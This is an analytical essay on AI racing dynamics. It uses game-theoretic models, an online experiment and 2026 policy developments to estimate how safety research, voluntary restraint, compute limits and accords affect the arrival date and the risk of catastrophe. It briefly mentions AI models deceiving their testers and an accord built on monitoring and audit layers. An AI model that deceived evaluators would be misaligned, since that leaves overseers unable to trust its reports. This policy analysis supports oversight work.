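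$$p_n = \frac{e^{-\kappa T(x_n)}}{\sum_m e^{-\kappa T(x_m)}}$$

The contest sensitivity $\kappa$ measures how much arriving early helps. In the scenario it is 0.075 a month, so a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Each lab wants to maximise

$$U_n = \exp\!\left(-\frac1N\sum_m H(x_m)\right)e^{-rT(x_n)}\,(\Pi p_n + B)$$

The three factors are the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe, the discount for the lab's own arrival date at the monthly rate $r$, and the expected stake.

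Suppose all the labs are level and one considers arriving a month sooner. That raises its own cumulative hazard by $v$, the value of a month, but the industry's hazard by only $v/N$. The lab gains $r$ because it discounts its stake over one month less. Its chance of the prize rises by $\kappa\frac1N(1-\frac1N)$. Multiplying this by the prize and dividing by the lab's stake, $\Pi/N + B$, gives a proportional gain of $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$, where $\pi = \Pi/(\Pi+NB)$ is the prize's share of everything the labs could own. The lab stops speeding up when cost and gain are equal:

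$$\frac vN = r + \frac{\kappa(N-1)\pi}{N}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

The right side is the racing hurdle, the minimum reduction in hazard a lab requires before it accepts one more month of delay.

Suppose a common rule sets the same research share for all labs to maximise their joint payoff. The full hazard then counts toward that payoff, and speed no longer affects the prize, because some lab wins it whatever the share. The hurdle therefore drops to $r$.

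With three labs, $r$ at 0.25 percent a month and $\pi$ at one half, the racing hurdle is 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the common rule's 0.25 percent. Of the 8.3 percentage points, 0.25 come from discounting, 0.50 from the hazard externality (each lab ignores the two thirds of the hazard that falls on the others), and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

| | Research share | Length of takeoff, months | Probability of catastrophe |
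|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The 69-month takeoff is more than four years longer than the race, a difference far larger than the American lead over China. A rule that binds only American labs is closer to the case in the 47 percent row.

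The effect of removing the contest depends on whether labs already count all the hazard their own research adds. Removing the contest first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk between racing and the common rule. If each lab instead counted all of its own hazard but still competed for the prize, research would fall to 3.1 percent and the risk to 33 percent, and removing the contest after that would close only the last 27 points. The contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other, because a lab that counts a third of the hazard gives three times the weight to every gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize.

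The hurdle rises with the number of labs, from 5.0 percent a month with two to 10.6 percent with four. This agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who also found that a more divided industry favours speed. Gan's table assumes that adding a lab splits the same total hazard among more labs. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, individual labs may do less research as the industry grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan computed, from one lab to five.

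Both forces would also disappear if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would move the whole industry's frontier, so each would bear all the hazard it created. Labs would choose the same speed as under the common rule. Real open-source releases come late and leave some research private, so part of the race would remain. They also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan's model leaves out.

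### Labs speed up when safety improves

More productive safety research changes the value of a month of delay but not the racing hurdle that this value must meet. At a 50 percent research share, the value is already close to its peak, so more productive research lowers it slightly, and it falls below the hurdle. Labs then speed up until it meets the hurdle again. Because the value rises slowly with the research share, labs speed up a lot to make up a small shortfall.

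| Productivity of safety research (fitted value = 1) | Risk if research stays at 50% of compute | Research share that racing labs choose | Risk when they race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 86% | 95% | 89% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 | 32% | 95% | 44% |

When research becomes 1.25 times as productive, the risk would fall by 12 points if the labs kept the same speed, but it falls by only 9 because they race faster. Across the three higher rows, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk. Safety research is still worth doing, but a funder who assumes a fixed arrival date will overstate its benefit by roughly a third to a half.

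The first row shows the opposite response. When safety research is weak, delay reduces risk so little that labs go as fast as they can. Raising the productivity of safety research from 0.75 to the fitted value would lower the risk from 89 to 81 percent if labs stayed at 95 percent research. But higher productivity also makes delay more effective, so labs slow to 50 percent and the risk falls to 75 percent. Whether labs add to a safety gain or offset it therefore depends on how productive safety research was to begin with.

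Requiring more safety research has a similar effect to improving it. If every lab must give safety 10 percent of its compute, other research rises from 50 to 59 percent and the risk falls to 67.5 percent. If the requirement is 25 percent, other research rises to 75 percent, leaving nothing for customers, and the risk falls to 53.6 percent. By Gan's equations, the risk would have fallen to about 46 percent if other research had stayed at 50 percent. Adding a speed rule for all labs to the 25 percent requirement would lower the risk to 4.1 percent.

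Some people worried about AI risk make the stronger claim that safety research can make the deployment of a dangerous system more likely. Companies hold back a product that visibly fails, because customers won't buy it, and a system they think might kill them. Safety work that fixes the visible failures removes the reason to wait, even if a rarer and worse failure remains. A company also accepts more risk than the public would, because other people bear most of the loss from a catastrophe.

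How much this matters depends on whether safety comes in degrees. If a partly aligned system does proportionately less harm, more research always helps when companies will deploy anyway. But if a system is either safe or fatal and the problem is very hard, a little research may barely change the chance that the system is safe while greatly raising the chance that somebody deploys it. The table above omits this effect because the labs in Gan's model choose how fast to go, not whether to deploy.

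Cheaper compute raises the same problem, because companies can spend the saving on safety or on speed. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled companies that buy compute and divide it between the performance of their systems, $p$, and safety. Write $X_p$ and $X_s$ for the two amounts. The odds $s$ that a company does not cause a disaster are

$$s = A\,X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}, \qquad p = B\,X_p^{\beta}$$

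Here $A$ and $B$ are constants. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how well safety and performance respond to compute, and $\theta$ measures how much harder it is to make a stronger system safe. If a company buys $c$ times as much compute for both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by $c^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, four times the compute raises the odds by 41 percent if $\theta$ is 0.5, but halves them if $\theta$ is 2.

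Jensen and colleagues solved numerically for what competing companies would do, and the result depended on the same comparison. When the companies are identical, higher compute prices make them safer only if $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$, meaning that strong systems are hard enough to make safe. In that case, a fall in the price of compute makes the race more dangerous even if no company becomes more reckless.

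They also examined subsidies to one company. A large enough subsidy can make the chance of disaster arbitrarily small, because the favoured company gets so far ahead that it can afford to be careful. A small one can reduce safety, because the company spends much of it on performance. Subsidising the most cautious company, which Jensen and colleagues define as the one that believes safety is most expensive to achieve, usually helps if it is far more cautious than its rivals but often does harm if it is only somewhat more cautious. Someone who wants to back the more cautious of two labs therefore has to know how large the difference between them is.

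### What happens when one lab slows

A lab may also slow down on its own, hoping others will follow. Gan fixes one of the three labs at a lower research share and lets the other two respond.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk | Risk if all three adopted the restrained share | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
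| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

When only one of three labs follows the rule, risk falls by a little less than a third as much as it would if the rule bound all three. In the first row, risk falls by 18 points, a large benefit to the world, but by Gan's formulas the lab's chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1 percent. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even after allowing for the lower risk of catastrophe, while each rival's payoff roughly doubles. A common rule at the same share would more than triple each lab's payoff.

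The rivals' response can go either way. When one lab slows, each of the others has a better chance of the prize. That makes each month of head start more valuable, as long as its chance is below one half, because close contests are where a head start counts most. It also gives the lab more to lose in a catastrophe. For a small act of restraint among labs that are otherwise level, rivals slow down if

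$$\frac{\Pi}{B} > N(N-2)$$

and speed up if the prize is smaller than that. With two labs the other one always slows. With three, the prize has to be more than three times a lab's enterprise value, and with four, more than eight times. Gan's scenario has three labs and a prize of exactly three times the enterprise value, so a small act of restraint leaves rivals' speed unchanged. The large cuts in the table do slow them, because a lab that drops out almost completely leaves its two rivals with nearly an even chance each and much more to protect.

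In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge by all three labs to keep to the common speed would not hold. At that speed, the last month of delay removes a hazard of only 0.25 percent, and each lab would want to speed up again until that figure reached 8.3 percent. The labs also choose their research share only once, so none can punish another for breaking the pledge.

### Can firms hold back without a rule?

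Fudenberg and Koh work out when rivals that can observe and respond to each other may hold back without a regulator. As before, their two firms face a catastrophe hazard only once the leader has passed the rising safety threshold. The threshold rises at speed $g$, where a firm's full speed is 1. Firm $i$'s profit is $e^{\alpha A_i-\beta A_j}$, so its own capability $A_i$ raises profit at the rate $\alpha$ and its rival's capability $A_j$ lowers it at the rate $\beta$.

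In the earlier example, profits grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race and by 5 percent if both keep pace with a threshold that moves at half speed. Suppose $\alpha$ is 20 percent and $\beta$ is 10 percent. Slowing together lowers each firm's annual profit growth by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, or 5 percentage points. A firm that slows alone loses $(1-g)\alpha$, or 10 percentage points, because it also falls behind its rival. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, these two numbers are the boundaries between the possible outcomes.

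| Hazard above the threshold, per year | What the firms do from a tie at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Race |
| 5% to 10% | Race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10% | Keep pace with safety |

When the hazard is low, a firm that races is guaranteed at least what it would earn if both raced. Both firms earn less than that by holding back together, so no agreement to do so can last. If the hazard is above 10 percent, a firm at the threshold gains by holding back briefly, even against a rival that never slows, because the danger it avoids outweighs the profit growth it gives up. Endless racing therefore cannot be an equilibrium. In the middle range, both firms would prefer to advance only as fast as safety improves, but neither can bring this about by slowing alone.

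Faster safety progress makes firms more willing to hold back in this model, the opposite of its effect in most of Gan's table. Safety research here sets how fast firms can safely go. If the threshold rises at 0.8 of full speed instead of 0.5, firms give up less growth by keeping pace with it. The two dividing lines fall to 2 and 4 percent, so firms that would have raced at a hazard of 4.5 percent now hold back. For Gan's labs, restraint becomes less useful as safety research improves, because research that is already productive leaves less danger for an extra month to remove. In both models, better safety research can bring arrival forward. Firms that keep pace with a faster-rising threshold reach any given capability sooner, without added danger.

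Restraint also has to begin before capability rises far above the threshold. If capability is already far above it, the firms keep racing even under the strategy that calls for pacing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and being exposed in the meantime.

The firms can sustain restraint if each paces itself as long as the other does and threatens to race forever after any breach. This works whenever both earn more by pacing than by racing and can see each other's capabilities. But AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag $L$ before a firm's capability becomes public. A firm that cheats can race unseen for that long and build a lead of $L(1-g)$ that its rival cannot close by racing afterwards.

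In the example, with profits discounted at 15 percent a year, their formula gives the longest lag that restraint can survive.

| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 5.1% | 2.4 months |
| 5.5% | 1 year |
| 7% | 4.7 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

Secrecy is therefore most harmful when the danger is barely large enough to make restraint worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who follow a company's internal models could shorten the lag.

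Knowing more about rivals usually adds danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model but can help in Fudenberg and Koh's, because teams can use the information differently. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so a team that learns a rival is close can only respond by cutting precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms interact continuously, so they can use the same information to catch a rival that cheats. Transparency should therefore help if labs can respond to each other over months, but it could hurt if one final sprint decides the outcome.

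### An experiment with a two-player race

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play companies developing a technology, and analysed the choices of 338 participants from 172 pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in every round. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after the fifth had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, far more than anyone could expect to earn from the rounds.

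Unsafe choices carried a private risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a set maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. At 90 percent, a player who won by choosing Unsafe in every round had a one in ten chance of keeping the money.

The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum of 60 percent as with 90 percent, and their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices. In a later analysis of 2,888 decisions, the opponent's last move was the best predictor of a player's next choice. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of choosing Unsafe next by 80 to 90 percent.

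The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a quarter, but the result was barely significant ($p = 0.048$) and lost significance when the researchers left out the player's first choice. The effect of a lead tended to disappear for players who had just played Unsafe. The researchers also warn that their later analyses show only associations, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the game.

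The experiment is better evidence about restraint than about catastrophe. Players matched each other's moves, as Fudenberg and Koh's threat requires, which suggests that one careful player may make the other somewhat more careful. But a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment could not show whether players would ignore a shared hazard. Players also had no option to pause.

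### An accord with no limit on speed

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord calls for companies to have four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the other three (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is voluntary and creates no new regulation. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

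The accord leaves each lab free to choose its research share, so the racing hurdle stays at 8.3 percent a month and, in Gan's scenario, the race does not slow. The audits could still lower the risk by making labs do more or better safety work. The earlier calculations put a rough limit on this, since the risk would fall only to 53.6 percent even if audits led every lab to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety. If audits made safety research more productive instead, labs would lose about a quarter to a third of the gain by going faster. Gan does not model the audits themselves, so we cannot tell from these numbers whether they would catch a dangerous system.

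Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that the auditors could also tell each lab how advanced its rivals' unreleased models are, which would shorten the lag that makes cheating attractive. The accord does not require anyone to publish audit results, but the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and could share such information there. Antitrust law may limit what they can discuss, since an agreement among competitors to slow down can look like a cartel. The accord leaves room for later laws, but even if the four layers became law, each company could still choose its own speed.

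### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan's large gap between racing and a common rule partly reflects the assumption that labs choose one research share for the whole takeoff. A lab cannot keep to a slower pace for six months and then respond to what its rivals did. Since a common rule would more than triple each lab's payoff, the threat to resume racing ought to be a strong deterrent if labs could see each other's shares. The model may therefore understate what labs could achieve by agreement alone. It may also understate the danger of a late sprint, because no lab can speed up when it sees that the takeoff is nearly over.

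The contest sensitivity, $\kappa$, has little evidence behind it. Gan chose it so that three racing labs would put 50 percent of compute into research, which is itself an assumption about how fast labs would go. The 8.3 percent hurdle follows from that assumption and is not independent evidence for it. The exercise does show that discounting and the hazard externality, at 0.75 percent a month together, cannot explain such a fast race when a month of delay removes 8.3 percent. Something else must push the labs, and Gan's candidate is the prize. The predicted speed is very sensitive to $\kappa$. Halving it cuts research from 50 to 8 percent and the risk from 75 to 49 percent, while doubling it sends research to the 95 percent limit. A hurdle of 6.8 percent would give a research share of 25 percent, and a hurdle of 8.9 percent would give 75 percent, so small errors in the size of the prize make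 large differences to the race.

Gan's model leaves out what labs earn from customers during the takeoff, so a lab gains nothing when it moves compute from research to customers. If it did gain, labs would give up less by slowing and would go more slowly for the same prize. But customers also tend to prefer the best model, so revenue could push labs to race as well, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The omission also affects the offset. When safety improves, Gan's labs lose nothing by moving compute from customers to research, and a lab that lost revenue by doing so would probably speed up less.

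No value of $\kappa$ makes a 50 percent research share an equilibrium when the full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. A takeoff that short is plausible, since the AI Futures Project's published median forecasts run from 9 to 18 months. With a 9-month takeoff, each month at a dangerous level is so hazardous that the value of a month peaks at a 16 percent research share. A lab whose rivals choose 50 percent would then do better by almost stopping or by racing at full speed. If $\kappa$ stays at 0.075 instead, the labs race at 95 percent in takeoffs of 9 and 12 months, and at 33 percent in one of 36 months. If safety research is half as productive, none of the shares that Gan tested is an equilibrium when every lab chooses it.

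The level of danger affects both the size of the problem and its causes. At a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the racing hurdle is 1.7 percent a month, about 7 times the hurdle under a common rule, and a common rule lowers the risk by 21 points instead of 69. Averaged over the two orders of removal, the contest accounts for 44 percent of the gap, down from 65 percent. Below a risk of about 12 percent, a month of delay removes less than 0.75 percent, so discounting and the hazard externality alone push labs past a 50 percent research share. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, and labs that believed them would exceed that share even with no prize to win.

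## How far can safety spending or policy actually move the date?

Cook and Corlouer held the arrival date fixed because they expected any delay that safety funders could cause to be too small to change the best spending schedule much, particularly if AGI was near. They were less confident of this for long timelines. They gave no calculation, but their inputs suggest why. Their funder has $4 billion and buys influence that gets more expensive over time, and a law that takes years to pass cannot delay a system that arrives before it passes. If AGI is decades away, laws have time to pass and affect several generations of systems, but the funder would have to keep spending because its influence halves in under three years.

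Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, mixed two forecasts of AI's arrival, with medians of 2027 and 2039, and recalculated the best spending schedule as the funder's confidence moved between them. When the funder went from near certainty in the later forecast to near certainty in the earlier one, changing the schedule to match raised the probability of success by 40 percent in relative terms. Adjusting for shifts in confidence of less than ten percentage points brought little or no gain. A ten-point shift moves the median of the mixture by between five months and two and a half years.

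A funder who can delay AGI by a few months therefore has little reason to redo the spending schedule, though the delay itself may still be valuable. Close to the best schedule, the loss from planning around a slightly wrong date grows with the square of the error, so small errors do little harm, while the benefit of a delay grows in proportion to its length. A planner can often treat the date as fixed when deciding when to spend, but can still make a serious mistake by ignoring effects on the date when deciding what to fund.

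The break-even rule for spillover gives a rough test of whether a project's effect on the arrival date is small enough to ignore. In Gan's scenario, if research speeds up throughout the takeoff, moving arrival by one day matters as much as changing later catastrophe hazard by about 0.2 percent. Ignoring the date therefore misstates a project's value by less than a tenth if the project moves arrival by less than half a day for each percent of later hazard it removes.

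### How progress responds to compute and researchers

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, looked at what happens to progress when compute grows more slowly. They measured progress by the time horizon, a metric from the AI evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of software task that an AI agent completes half the time, and it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Their model has two equations:

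$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \dot A \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $Y$ is the time horizon, $C$ is training compute and $E$ is compute for experiments. $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, so doubling $A$ has the same effect as doubling $C$. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra experiments help, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $E^\lambda/A^\beta$, which stays constant only if $A^\beta$ grows as fast as $E^\lambda$. Algorithms therefore eventually improve at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of experiment compute. If both kinds of compute grow at a rate $g$, then $AC$ grows at $(1+\lambda/\beta)g$. The time horizon has grown at a constant rate alongside compute, which implies that $F$ is a power law. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to $g$, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the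 growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, within which compute varies but the algorithms stay the same. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation across 30 data points, and 95 percent after they corrected for models trained on too little data for their size. The relationship flattens a little at the top, and they don't call the evidence decisive. When they applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI that can do a month-long task half the time arrived in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that can do it 80 percent of the time arrived seven years later than it otherwise would. An ordinary slowdown in investment could therefore delay these milestones by more than any donor could.

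The model assumes that compute, not labour, limits research, which rules out a runaway acceleration driven by automated researchers alone. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues give labour a weight $\alpha$ in producing algorithms. If $\alpha$ is one half and labour keeps growing as fast as compute used to, halving compute growth slows algorithmic progress by a quarter instead of a half. If AI systems supply the labour, limiting compute growth may slow progress much less than the main model implies, although AI workers also need compute to run.

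The historical evidence on this point conflicts. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace research compute. They found that the two are good substitutes in one version of their model, but complements in another that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. If they are complements, extra labour achieves little without extra compute. Nobody knows much about how well large numbers of AI researchers could divide up the work, either. Trammell suggests testing this by giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when the extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work.

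The steady trend in Whitfill and colleagues' data may also have ended. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models.

### Does AI-assisted research make delay harder?

METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in compute did not explain this. They tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when they included other labs' models.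 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

OpenAI's figures show a sharper change. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the logarithm of the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

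A rival explanation is that much of the improvement came from a backlog. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated progress in one model in about March 2026, just when the trend bends. At the old rate, two years of progress would account for only about a third of the fall since February. But if pretraining had stalled, the old rate understates what OpenAI's researchers were achieving, and the backlog could account for more of the fall.

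Google DeepMind has given mixed accounts of how much AI speeds up its progress. According to Decrypt, the lab reported in October that AI had not done so significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026)). According to METR (2026), the most uncertain link in forecasts of an acceleration is how strongly better models speed up algorithmic progress. Its researchers could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

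AI assistance makes some kinds of delay harder. When rivals work twice as fast, they close the same capability gap in half the time, so a leader's advantage lasts fewer months. Limits on compute may also leave part of the progress unaffected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee's view that a very large part of the acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently rather than from having more of it. If the speedup compounds, there is also less time to pass a law. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year.

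Regulators can also slow AI progress by restricting the use of AI in AI research, an option that barely existed in 2022. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed, removing all AI assistance would cut the pace from 2 to about 1.2, or by 40 percent. With a speedup of 1.4 and the same AI share, the cut would be 23 percent. A waiting period or a lag would achieve less because companies could keep using older models. Whether this opportunity outweighs the obstacles depends on the size of the speedup, and METR's range is wide enough to allow either answer.

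### A donor or a single researcher

Spillover from donor-funded research probably moves the date by no more than a few days. Suppose donors spent 1.4 billion dollars a year, which is 35 percent of Cook and Corlouer's 4 billion, the highest rate they recommend. If a fifth of this helped capabilities, the ratio the AI Futures Project assumed for safety compute, it would add the equivalent of 280 million dollars a year to capability research. According to You's figures, Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about 40 billion a year, so the spillover would equal 0.7 percent of its spending. In Gan's scenario, one percentage point of compute moves arrival by about three days, so the spillover would bring it forward by about two. The research would offset this if it cut later hazard by half a percent.

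A single researcher's labour matters even less. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* puts the workforce of each frontier lab in the single-digit thousands. If one lab had 5,000 staff and progress were proportional to headcount, one person leaving would delay an 18-month takeoff by under three hours. If only a fifth of the staff did research, the delay would be about half a day. A new method can have a larger effect because it can spread to every lab, and Christiano's guesses for RLHF ranged from a few days to two weeks. A researcher should therefore worry about the date mainly when a method is likely to spread widely or attract investors.

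Policy gives a donor more leverage. In Gould and Bostock's simulation, a 60-day waiting period causes a 126-day delay. A donor who raised the chance of such a law by one percentage point would add about 1.3 days of expected delay, worth 0.25 percent of later hazard by the same rule. A two-point increase would offset all the spillover from the 1.4 billion dollars. Nobody has a good estimate of what it costs to raise the chance by one point, and a campaign that provoked a backlash could lower it instead.

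To compare delay with research, a donor also needs to know how much risk the research removes, and Gan says nobody has measured this. The numbers in use, including Gan's fitted yield and Bostrom's rates of safety progress, are all judgments. Researchers can count how often a model deceives its testers, but no irreversible AI catastrophe has happened, so they have no data on how much reducing deception lowers the probability of catastrophe.

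In Cook and Corlouer's model, increasing starting money by 10 percent, or 400 million dollars, raises the discounted probability of success from 31.7 to 33.2 percent. In Gan's scenario, a month of delay raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25 to about 27 percent. By these numbers, a month of delay is worth roughly 600 million dollars of well-spent donations. The two models define success differently and their inputs are guesses, so this figure is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. It suggests that donors with a realistic chance of affecting policy should not dismiss delay as a cause, even though their research grants hardly change the arrival date.

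Donors have also become a smaller part of the field. Cook estimated spending on AI risk from 2005 to 2022 at about 365 million dollars, with 198 million going to research and 167 million to influence. That would pay for less than four days of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic roughly estimated that safety took 6 percent of its research compute in one week. If half of its compute goes to research, its safety compute costs about 300 million dollars a quarter, so Anthropic may now spend as much on safety compute in four months as Cook thought all donors had spent in 17 years.

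### A leading lab

A lab can change its own arrival date by months, but the world's arrival date depends on which lab finishes first. A lab can therefore move the world's date more by speeding up than by slowing down. In Gan's scenario, a lab that raises its research share from 50 to 95 percent finishes 3.4 months early, and if it was already in front, the world's date moves by the same amount. A lab that halves its research share finishes 4.1 months late, but the world's date moves by only two months if its nearest rival is two months behind and keeps its pace, and not at all if the two labs are level.

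Bostrom puts any developer's present lead at a few months, so a leading lab acting alone can delay arrival by roughly that much at most. Slowing down still reduces the danger from its own systems, even if the date doesn't move. The lab can have a larger effect by changing what its rivals do, either by making its restraint visible or by agreeing to common limits. It should never treat the date as fixed, because racing can bring arrival forward even when stopping would do little to delay it.

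### One government or several

Governments can restrain every lab in their territory at once, through rules on compute, research shares or the use of new models, but foreign rivals limit how long one country can delay AI alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if frontier development in the United States halted, which puts the longest unilateral delay at about a year. A group of governments that included the main rivals could sustain a longer delay.

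The delay from controlling compute depends on how much AI speeds up its own development. In Gan's takeoff model, the takeoff ends once the square root of research compute, added up over time, reaches a fixed total. The second column below uses this model and assumes that research keeps a constant share of compute. The third column applies Whitfill and colleagues' proportional rule to any later time horizon.

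| Growth of compute | Length of takeoff in Gan's scenario | Time to a milestone, Whitfill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 18 months | As on trend |
| Doubles every 12 months | 22.5 months | Twice as long |
| Stops growing | 31.7 months | Progress dwindles towards zero |

Halving the growth of compute delays the takeoff by 4.5 months in Gan's scenario. Under the proportional rule, the delay would be 18 months, which would double the takeoff's length. The delay is shorter in Gan's scenario because better models speed up research tenfold by the end, with or without more chips. The proportional rule leaves out this feedback, so it is probably a better guide to the years before AI automates research than to the takeoff. That fits Cook and Corlouer's view that distant dates are easier to move.

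A limit on the share of compute used for research also weakens with time. Under the assumptions of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which match those of the takeoff scenario, an agreement that cut every lab's research share to a quarter of its usual level would halve the pace of progress on the first day. A year later, that smaller share would contain as many chips as the original one did. Governments that want a lasting delay would have to keep lowering the share or fix the amount of research compute. Fixing the amount gives the 31.7-month takeoff in the table, a delay of nearly 14 months, which is probably longer than the United States could keep up alone.

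### Attempts to slow AI so far

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. No major lab announced that it was complying, and no government imposed a moratorium. The letter had no known effect on arrival dates. METR's time horizon kept doubling about every seven months through 2025, and a general six-month halt would have put it almost a full doubling behind its trend.

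In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow AI later and did not ask for a pause of a stated length. There is no sign yet that the letter has changed the arrival date.

Of the laws under discussion in late 2026, the waiting period in Amodei's November principles has the clearest link to the arrival date, but Congress has not enacted it. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power could delay an individual dangerous system, but it would not slow research that hasn't yet been shown to be dangerous. Nobody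 has published an estimate of the power's effect on the arrival date.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the newest proposal. Developers would agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and would not exceed a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. In response, Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's loss curve in December (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. It does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

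Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support limits on pre-training perplexity but would prefer other rules. Companies could game the measure, since a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Companies would also keep finding better algorithms they were not allowed to use, and could catch up quickly if the limit ended or somebody broke it. Larsen and colleagues reply that this backlog is harmful only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time did good, and they would also limit algorithmic progress.

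Their most serious doubt is about how much a cap on pretraining loss would delay arrival. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further training alone to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. That AI could then most likely build even more capable ones without exceeding the cap, so the delay would be much shorter than the recent fall in loss suggests.
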